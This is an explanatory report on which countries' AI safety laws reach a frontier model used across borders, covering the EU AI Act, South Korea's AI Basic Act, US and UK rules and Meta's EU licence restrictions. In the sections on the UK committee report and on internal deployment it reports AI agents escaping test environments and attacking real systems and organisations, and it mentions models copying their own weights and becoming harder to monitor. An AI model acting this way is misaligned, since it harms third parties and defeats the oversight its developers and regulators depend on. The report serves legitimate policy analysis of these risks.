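# Which Country's Safety Rules Govern a Frontier AI Model That Crosses Borders

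## What makes a country's rules apply to a model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and people almost everywhere use them. Since about 2023, governments have been writing safety rules that require companies to assess how dangerous a model is, test it, report accidents, and sometimes register it before the public gets access. Each government writes rules for its own territory, but the models are used across borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, from the European Union to Kenya. According to the paper, these governments must all govern models from elsewhere, whose makers they can neither license nor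 tax.

A government therefore needs some connection to a model before its rules can bind anyone. That connection is a legal trigger, meaning a fact about a company, model or transaction that brings it under a country's rules, such as a sale or head office there. A single model can quickly meet several triggers, as a hypothetical example shows.

### One model and five companies

Suppose a US company called Brazos trains a model called Tern in Texas, using 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Laws usually identify a frontier model by counting these operations, which are the single arithmetic steps of training. As the developer, Brazos picks the data, runs the training, decides on the safeguards and owns the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

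A Gulf state's investment fund put up some of the money and owns 9 percent of Brazos. The host is an American cloud company whose Irish subsidiary runs Tern on servers near Dublin. The distributor is a reseller in Paris that sells French businesses API access, which means their software sends requests to Tern over the internet while the weights stay on the host's machines. The downstream company is a phone maker that builds Tern into the assistant on a phone it sells in Berlin and Shanghai. In real deals, one company often fills several of these roles.

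The roles matter because laws assign duties by role, in different ways. Under the EU AI Act, the duties for a model fall on its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name, which here is Brazos. South Korea's law has a single category, the "AI business operator", which includes both Brazos and the phone maker. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, criticises this single category because it pushes developers to protect business customers who often have more control over how the system operates than the developers do.

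### Training, internal use and release

Suppose Brazos finishes training Tern in March. In April, Brazos's own engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. Customers get access to it in September.

Most governments use the training run mainly as a way to measure the model. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26. Tern is at thirty times the first threshold and three times the second. But EU and South Korean duties generally don't apply to a model trained in Texas, even one above these thresholds, until somebody offers it in the EU or South Korea. Schwab and colleagues examined systemic-risk provisions across their twenty jurisdictions and found that fewer than one in three applies to a model before release.

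Even fewer rules cover a developer's internal use of a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in the country's rules. This gap matters because a model can do harm without any customer using it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests; the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Between April and September, only American governments have firm authority over Tern, because Brazos, its engineers and its training computers are all in the United States.

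### The five triggers

| Trigger | What sets it off | In Tern's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in a market | Somebody offers the model, or a product containing it, to users in the country | The reseller's API customers in Paris bring in the EU AI Act |
| Place of business | A company has its head office, staff or machines in the country | A US agency can serve an order on Brazos in Texas |
| Control of the company | An owner there has the legal power to direct the company | The US government can reach the Dublin servers through the host's American parent |
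| Origin of chips or technology | The chips or the model come from a country that restricts their export | Brazos may need a US licence before it sends Tern's weights to Dublin |
| Contract | A company promises another company to follow a rule | The phone maker accepts Brazos's list of banned uses, in Shanghai as in Berlin |

Sale is the broadest of these. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the EU Act covers providers who place a model on the EU market, wherever their offices are, as well as systems and models whose output people use in the EU. South Korea claims a similar reach. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) interprets California's AI laws as applying to any company whose systems are available to Californians. So if the host moved Tern from its Irish servers to Canada, the EU Act would still apply to Brazos because of the sales in Paris.

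The Gulf fund's 9 percent stake in Brazos does not give it control, meaning the power to direct the company. The fund may get a board seat and a sympathetic hearing, but its government cannot use the stake to impose safety rules on Brazos, as it could if the fund bought the company.

Rules based on origin follow the technology, unlike rules based on sale. A developer can avoid a market country's rules by not selling there, but Brazos cannot avoid US rules this way because Tern is American technology. In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which took two models offline worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of that order, concludes that a government can withdraw any frontier model that customers use through a commercial interface, at any time and without notice.

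Unlike the other grounds, a contract doesn't need a government's involvement. It binds only those who sign, and the remedy for a breach is a lawsuit or a closed account. But contracts can extend one country's rules into another. If US rules require a host to keep certain customers from using American technology, it will write that condition into its terms, and a French company that signs them will have to follow US policy even if it does no business in America.

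### Whether a rule applies, bites or changes anything

Asking whether a country's rules "govern" a model can mean asking whether they apply on paper, whether the authority can enforce them, or whether they change what the company does. These questions can have quite different answers, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a good example.

On paper, the Act applies well beyond South Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table EU AI Act South Korea AI Framework Act Japan AI Promotion Act* (2025) gives its scope as conduct inside or outside the country that affects the Korean market or Korean users. So if Brazos opened its API to customers in Seoul, the Act would apply, even if Brazos had no office or server there. Large foreign companies must also name a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic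 Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a company must do this if it had 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue the year before, 10 billion won from AI services, or a million Korean users a day. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, describes the representative, a person or firm, as a ministry's way of checking on a company that is not in the country. The representative files the company's safety results, and its breaches count as the company's own.

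Park puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,000, which is 0.003 percent of the revenue that brings a company under the first threshold. The Ministry of Science and ICT can also issue corrective or suspension orders, which are much stronger measures. But it is delaying most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

*국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, reported that by 7 August 2026 only Anthropic had both named a representative and notified the ministry. Google had applied and was still completing its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished either. People in the industry told the reporter that the companies already had working contacts with the ministry and saw no hurry, and that some might be waiting for a pending amendment. A ministry official said the requirement depends on who actually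 runs the service, so a company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign head office operates the product. The three companies faced the same rule and the same small fine but responded differently, which suggests that the fine explains little of what any of them did.

Conversely, a company may follow a rule that does not bind it, because one worldwide standard costs less than several. When the rule is European, scholars call this the Brussels effect.

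### Several regimes at once

By September, no single country governs Tern. It falls under EU law through Paris and Berlin, and under US federal law through Texas and the technology's origin. California's rules may also apply if Californians use it. Chinese rules apply to the phone in Shanghai, although the phone maker, rather than Brazos, may have to satisfy the regulator.

Usually Brazos has to meet all the duties that apply to it, but the hard cases are those in which the duties conflict. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) rates the conflict between the extraterritorial claims of the EU, the United States and China as high and finds no international mechanism for settling it, so each company has to work out its own answer.

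When two countries' rules conflict, permission in one does not cancel a ban in the other. If the US orders Brazos to withdraw Tern, customers in Paris lose it even if the EU has no objection. If only the EU objects, Tern leaves Paris but keeps running in Texas. A ban by the home country, where the developer has its head office or from which its technology comes, reaches further than a ban by a market country. This holds for API access, where somebody can switch the model off. It mostly fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and neither government can recall the copies.

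Overlapping rules still leave gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that a country's own frontier rules bind foreign providers only when they sell into its territory or operate there. The rules don't cover a foreign provider that does neither, or a state that runs a model on its own machines. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU, US, Chinese and Indian regimes all cover a model and its data, but none covers the agent, the software that acts on the model's output. If so, Brazos could comply with every regime and no regulator would oversee what Tern does once it starts booking flights. That claim may be too strong, since general law on contracts and harm applies to whoever runs the agent, but it fairly describes the AI-specific rules.

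### Who has binding rules in late 2026

Binding safety duties on the companies that build frontier models are still rare. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are in binding law, and economy-wide duties on providers are in force in just two of their twenty jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea. Their sample excludes the United States and China.

The EU's AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on providers of models that carry systemic risk. The powers to enforce these rules and impose sanctions took effect in August 2026, as 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. The most detailed safety measures are in a voluntary Code of Practice that binds only the companies that sign it.

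South Korea's frontier duties cover systems above 10^26 operations that also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect life, safety or basic rights. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the threshold and only a few American ones seemed likely to, so the frontier duties in practice fell on foreign developers. In November 2026 the government decided to revise this Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

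The US federal government has no general AI statute. Its binding power over frontier models comes from export controls, and a June 2026 executive order added a process for government review before release. Some states, including California and New York, have passed their own frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations duties concerning catastrophic risk and serious safety incidents.

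China also has binding rules, but no single AI law. Its rules cover particular kinds of service, such as generative AI and deepfakes, and the labelling of synthetic content.

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 that relies on guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Schwab and colleagues found Japanese instruments in all four areas they studied, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but none of the instruments was hard law.

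The United Kingdom relies on existing laws, such as those on data protection and product safety, and on the regulators who already apply them. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that ministers had not ruled out more. In November the parliamentary committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to a model or to stop one. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His worry is about the sale trigger, because a rule that applies only where a developer sells gives the developer a reason not to sell there. Whether a developer would give up the British market over safety duties is an empirical question, and South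 Korea's first year provides little evidence, because a $20,000 fine that the ministry is mostly not collecting would not drive anyone out.

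## How the EU AI Act reaches a model trained elsewhere

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. American and Chinese companies train most of the models that carry the heaviest duties, so in practice the Act depends on the sale trigger to reach them.

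Under Article 2, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained the model. Brazos, the hypothetical Texan developer of Tern, has the same duties as a developer in Lyon once both sell their models in the EU. If the Lyon company sold its model only in Brazil, it would have no duties as a model provider, even though it trained the model in France.

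Article 2 also covers companies in the EU that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A system here is a finished product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the output rule as covering models too, but its wording covers only systems. A model developer's own duties therefore depend on whether and when its model reaches the EU market.

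### What counts as placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give nine examples, listed here with Tern as the model.

| Route | What Brazos would be doing |
|---|---|
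| Software library or package | Publishing Tern in a package that European programmers can install |
| API | Selling French businesses access over the internet |
| Public catalogue or repository | Posting Tern's weights for download |
| Physical copy | Shipping the weights on a drive |
| Cloud service | Letting EU customers run Tern through a cloud company |
| Customer's own machines | Installing a copy at a bank in Frankfurt |
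| Web chatbot | Opening a Tern chat site to Europeans |
| Mobile app | Putting a Tern app in European app stores |
| Internal processes | Using Tern in-house for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU |

In the last example, unlike the others, nobody outside Brazos uses the model. This case matters later for models that a company never releases.

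A company that hosts or passes on a model does not usually become its provider. If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. By the same logic, Brazos keeps the model duties even though Tern has a cloud host in Dublin and a reseller in Paris.

The model also has to be general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. Tern was trained with 3 × 10^26, which is 3,000 times that threshold and also above the higher threshold for systemic risk. The rule has exceptions, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations.

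### A model that arrives inside somebody else's product

Suppose Brazos has no European customers. It sells API access in Taipei to a Taiwanese phone maker, which builds Tern into its phone assistant and sells 200,000 of these phones in Germany. Germans are now using Tern, even though Brazos has supplied nothing in the EU.

The Commission deals with this case in a rule that is paragraph 56 in some versions of the guidelines and paragraphs 58 and 59 in others. It works like this:

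1. If the developer itself supplied the model to a company on the EU market, the developer is the provider, and the rest of the rule is not needed.
2. If the developer supplied it only outside the EU, and the customer built it into a system that it then sold or put into service in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market from that moment.
3. The developer is then the provider, unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover building the model into products meant for the EU.
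4. If the developer did exclude the EU, the company that built the product is the provider.

If Brazos has not excluded the EU market, its deal in Taipei makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk, with all the duties that follow, on the day the first phone goes on sale in Germany. The maximum fine for a provider is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so if Brazos turns over €10 billion a year, its maximum is €300 million. The phone maker has separate duties for the assistant as an AI system, but none for Tern itself.

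In the other branch, Brazos's contract in Taipei bars any use of Tern in the EU, including in products bound for the EU, and the phone maker ships the phones to Germany anyway. Now the phone maker is Tern's provider. Say it sells a million phones a year worldwide at €400 each, so its turnover is €400 million. Three percent of that is €12 million, so the €15 million figure applies, which is 3.75 percent of its turnover. (The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and any smaller company faces a maximum above 3 percent.)

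Compliance may be a bigger problem for the phone maker than the fine. It would have to document how Brazos trained and tested Tern, publish a summary of the training data, and assess the model for systemic risks. But it has only API access, and Brazos has little reason to help because it has excluded the EU. Without a new deal between the two companies, the phone maker can hardly comply, so its realistic choices are to drop the assistant from its German phones or use another model. By excluding the EU, Brazos shifts the legal duties to a company that cannot carry them out, which in practice works much like a ban on the model there.

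The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that the Commission gave no further guidance on how a developer must word or enforce an exclusion. The firm sees a possible opening for developers who want to release a model region by region, including those who want to avoid compliance duties. A contract clause that names the EU and forbids integration looks safe, but a list of "supported countries" that omits the EU looks much weaker if the service still accepts European traffic. Meta has already put an exclusion in a model licence.

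An exclusion also doesn't help a developer that already sells the model in the EU. In the original example, where a reseller offers Tern in Paris, Brazos is the provider regardless of its contract with the phone maker.

The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its own enforcement on them. A company could challenge this rule in court using the Act's definition of a provider, which is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, *and* places it on the market under its own name. If Brazos had not excluded the EU market, it could argue that it developed Tern but placed nothing on that market. If Brazos had excluded it, the phone maker could argue that it neither developed Tern nor had anybody develop it. The Commission argues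 from the Act's purpose that every general-purpose model in use in the EU should comply, so somebody has to be responsible for each. No court has settled the question.

### What a provider owes

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation, including on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) and national authorities on request. It must give companies the information they need to build on the model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

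The copyright duty applies to training outside the EU more directly than the other duties do. EU law lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining, and a provider must have a policy to identify and respect those reservations. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the copying for training took place. So Brazos cannot defend itself simply by saying that it copied a French newspaper's archive in Texas, under American law. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself, so this question too may end up in court.

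Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market, so Brazos needs one in, say, Vienna. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. It must end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack. The Commission counts both the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside system as reportable incidents.

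The Commission holds that these risk duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with the large pre-training run (the first stage of training, which builds general ability). Tern's pre-training takes place in Texas, months before any European can use the model.

Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain a model if that is impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and justify the resulting gap in compliance.

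### A notice that can fall due before release

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training begins and to send the notice if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

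Suppose Brazos reserves its computers on 1 October 2025 and expects to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Its notice to the Commission is due by 15 October. Training finishes in March 2026, and Tern goes on sale in September, about eleven months after the notice. Brazos has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so Tern's true figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^26.

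A developer that trains a model with no plan to sell it in Europe is not a provider and does not have to notify the Commission. In its guidance for August 2025, the Commission asked for notices from companies that were training, or planning to train, such a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. If Brazos decides only in August 2026 to sell in Paris, the two weeks for giving notice presumably start then. That leaves a company some room to delay notice by putting off the decision.

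When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Brazos could cite poor results on capability tests but not its safeguards, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to have systemic risk even if its safeguards are good. If a provider sends no notice, the Commission can still classify the model as having systemic risk and fine the company.

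### Models that stay inside the company

Between April and September, only Brazos's own engineers use Tern. Whether the Act covers that use is the most disputed question about its reach. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. Developers use models in-house for long periods. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

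On the broad reading, internal use can bring a company under the Act in several ways. A company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU is a provider of that system, so the Act could cover Brazos if its Dublin office used a coding tool based on Tern. A company located in the EU that uses an AI system is covered as its user. If engineers in Texas use the tool to write software for customers in Paris, the rule on output that people use in the EU could also cover Brazos. Those rules apply to AI systems. For models, under the Commission's ninth example, in-house use counts as placing a model on the market when the work is essential to a service for third parties. Tern would arguably meet that test if it did a large part of the work behind a product that Brazos already sells in Europe.

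The narrow reading rests on the Act's exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, what Brazos does with Tern before September is development, and the Act does not apply to it.

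Both readings have weak points. Few companies could claim that an internal model serves *only* science if it also writes their commercial software. On the other reading, the duties start with pre-training, as the Commission says, but the exemption in Article 2(8) seems to apply then as well. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the early duties as conditions of a later sale. Brazos may train and test as it likes, but if it sells Tern in September, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks throughout. If it never sells Tern, the conditions don't apply, and the Commission has little basis for imposing the duties beyond its ninth example.

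The exemption in Article 2(8) also gives limited protection to companies that release successive versions of a model. It ends when the model goes on the market, and the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. So if Brazos retrains Tern in October and tests the new version in-house, the Commission can argue that the exemption does not apply because the model is already on the market.

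This question became practical in 2026, when AI agents under test at several companies broke into real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. In September Google reported a similar incident with Gemini, also involving three companies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, asked the Commission about such cases. It answered that providers must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, from the start of pre-training until the model's retirement. The Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of code for programmers. This implies that the Commission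 thinks the reporting duty covers accidents during testing.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act is a product law built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but the Office lacks the resources and political backing to use them.

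Article 2(8) supports arguments on both sides. It excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial and does not fit an escape.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

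A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a framework that states how it will judge risks, which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches them. It must examine four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, which Pistillo takes as a hint that the drafters had internal use in mind. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model that includes its risk assessment and safeguards. In most cases it must also bring in independent outside evaluators.

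The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. After an incident, the company has to reassess the risk and add safeguards if the risk is no longer acceptable.

The Act imposes the same duties on a company whether or not it signs the Code, but signing has practical benefits. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

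When the Commission published its first list in August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it cannot rely on the Code for the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No Chinese developer was on the list. The companies that build most American frontier models had therefore accepted the Code's safety commitments, while the developers of the leading Chinese models were subject only to the Act.

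### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can also evaluate models before release, but lawyers disagree about whether it can.

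The 3 percent is calculated on worldwide turnover, so the fine can be large even for a developer that does little business in Europe. If Brazos earned €200 million of its €10 billion in the EU, the maximum fine of €300 million would be one and a half times its yearly European sales. The Commission's power over the market, however, stops at the EU's borders. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out another limit to Soares, which is that a provider can tell the regulator it has shut down the model and now uses a different one.

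The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler's date is the better one because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office. The later date may reflect when the news became public.

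The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

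OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about their agents. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin reported that lawyers thought the research exemption put testing outside the Office's authority.

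The Commission's questions seem designed to get around that objection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Harm in Europe would give the EU a stronger claim to act, since the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. The questions about later changes concern how the companies now manage risk from models that Europeans already use, and the exemption is no defence for those models.

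On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. As of 6 December the Commission had announced no fines or restrictions on any model under these rules.

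The AI Office has limited capacity to go further. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, including people who promote AI research and adoption rather than supervise models. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a way for companies that build on a model to report its provider, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Both channels bring in information that the Office would struggle to find itself. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argued that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the means to check claims about computing power and test results. For a model trained in Texas, that would mean checking records that Brazos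 keeps in the United States.

Draft procedural rules would let six kinds of investigative step each restart the Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, and a case over one of the 2026 incidents would probably be the court's first chance to rule on how far the research exemption goes.

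## Meta and the European market

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has treated the EU as a separate market more openly than most American developers. Between 2024 and 2026 it withheld some of its models from European companies, refused to sign the Code of Practice, and launched an AI agent in the EU three months after its US launch. Offering different models, features, dates or terms in different markets is called fragmentation, and it is the opposite of the Brussels effect. The AI Act explains only part of Meta's record. The company has given different reasons for different products, and the clearest documented change in its terms resulted from British consumer law rather than an AI law.

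### The image models of 2024

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Meta was mainly complaining about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It wanted to train its models on what Europeans post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024 it had paused that plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's use of personal data for the whole EU because the company's European head office is in Dublin.

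Meta's other releases fit this account. In the same month it offered Europeans Llama 3.1, a text-only model whose largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the Act had been the obstacle, Meta would have had the most reason to withhold this model. Meta also planned to offer the multimodal models in the United Kingdom, where data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR, because it saw less uncertainty there. So it objected less to the text of the law than to how EU regulators were applying it.

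### The Llama 4 licence

Meta carried out its decision through licences. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it gave European developers no right to use the versions that read images, and it repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. The clause had a greater effect the second time. Llama 3.2 included small text-only models that Europeans could still use, but both of the first Llama 4 models read images, so European developers were shut out of the whole release. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* describes the restriction as new, although Meta had already applied it to Llama 3.2.

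Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with "a principal place of business" there. The restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains such a model.

This clause depends on the developer's address, not on where the model is used. A start-up in Munich may not build on Llama 4, even for a product it sells only in Brazil, while a start-up in Ohio may build on it and sell the result in Munich. The clause is less clear for international groups. An American company's Irish subsidiary is a separate company with a principal place of business in Dublin, so it seems to fall under the exclusion, while a branch office of the same American company probably doesn't.

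Meta now gave "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act as its reason, according to The Decoder. Nine months earlier it had complained about a different law. Data protection had since become less of an obstacle, and in April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on Europeans' public posts after all.

### Who answers for a Llama 4 product sold in Germany

Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties for a model can fall on the downstream company if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. Suppose the Ohio start-up, Larkfield, builds Llama 4 into an app that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars, and starts selling it in Germany in March 2026.

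Meta could be the provider before Larkfield does anything, because it published the weights and the Commission counts a public upload as placing a model on the market. Meta could reply that it never offered Europeans the model because it gave them no licence. If that reply succeeds and an American company brings the model into the EU, the question becomes whether Meta excluded the EU clearly enough.

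Meta's exclusion of European developers almost certainly did not shift the duties for Llama 4 to Larkfield. An exclusion has to cover products meant for the EU market, but Meta expressly allowed Europeans to use other people's products that contain the model, which is what Larkfield sells. Meta would therefore be the provider of Llama 4, and Larkfield would have duties only for its app. To shift the model duties to Larkfield, Meta would have had to forbid it to offer the app in the EU at all.

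Meta's reply could also leave it less time to comply. If the upload in April 2025 put Llama 4 on the market, Meta has until August 2027, like other providers of older models. If Meta persuades the Commission that the upload did not count, Llama 4 enters the EU market with Larkfield's app in March 2026, and the duties apply at once. No court has ruled on this, but Meta would do better to accept that Llama 4 entered the market in 2025.

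The exclusion might protect Meta in one case. If the Munich start-up ignored the licence and sold a Llama 4 product, Meta could point to the clause that excludes companies of that kind. The start-up might then become the provider of a model it had no right to use.

The Commission published its guidelines three months after the Llama 4 licence, so Meta's lawyers could not have drafted the clause to meet them. But the clause does very little to protect Europeans from a risky model, because they can still use the model in products from Ohio or London. It mainly puts European developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors in their own market. The Decoder saw the exclusion as part of a dispute in which Meta was pressing for either clearer guidance or looser rules.

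### Refusing the Code of Practice

In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected mainly that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", PPC Land reported. He predicted that European rules would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models and hold back European companies that build on them. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the Act.

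Kaplan has a point about scope. Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to evaluate its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't mention the Code's outside evaluators or its two-day deadline for some incident reports. However, codes of practice are meant to fill in such details under the Act, and a company that objects to those details doesn't have to sign the Code.

The argument about uncertainty is weaker, because the Commission says companies that refuse to sign must show by other means that they meet the same duties, and Meta won't know whether its method is good enough until the Commission examines it. Meta may have preferred this because it can dispute an unclear duty, whereas a signatory has already accepted the Commission's reading.

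Refusing to sign the Code therefore did not release Meta from any of the Act's duties. Meta must still meet the documentation and copyright requirements of Article 53 for its general-purpose models on the EU market, and the risk requirements of Article 55 for any that have systemic risk. The maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be nearly $5 billion, based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion.

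The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, despite the businesses' letter. Kaplan's prediction about deployment has not held up well for Meta, which launched its newest product in the EU in December 2026, four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

### The Muse models and their weights

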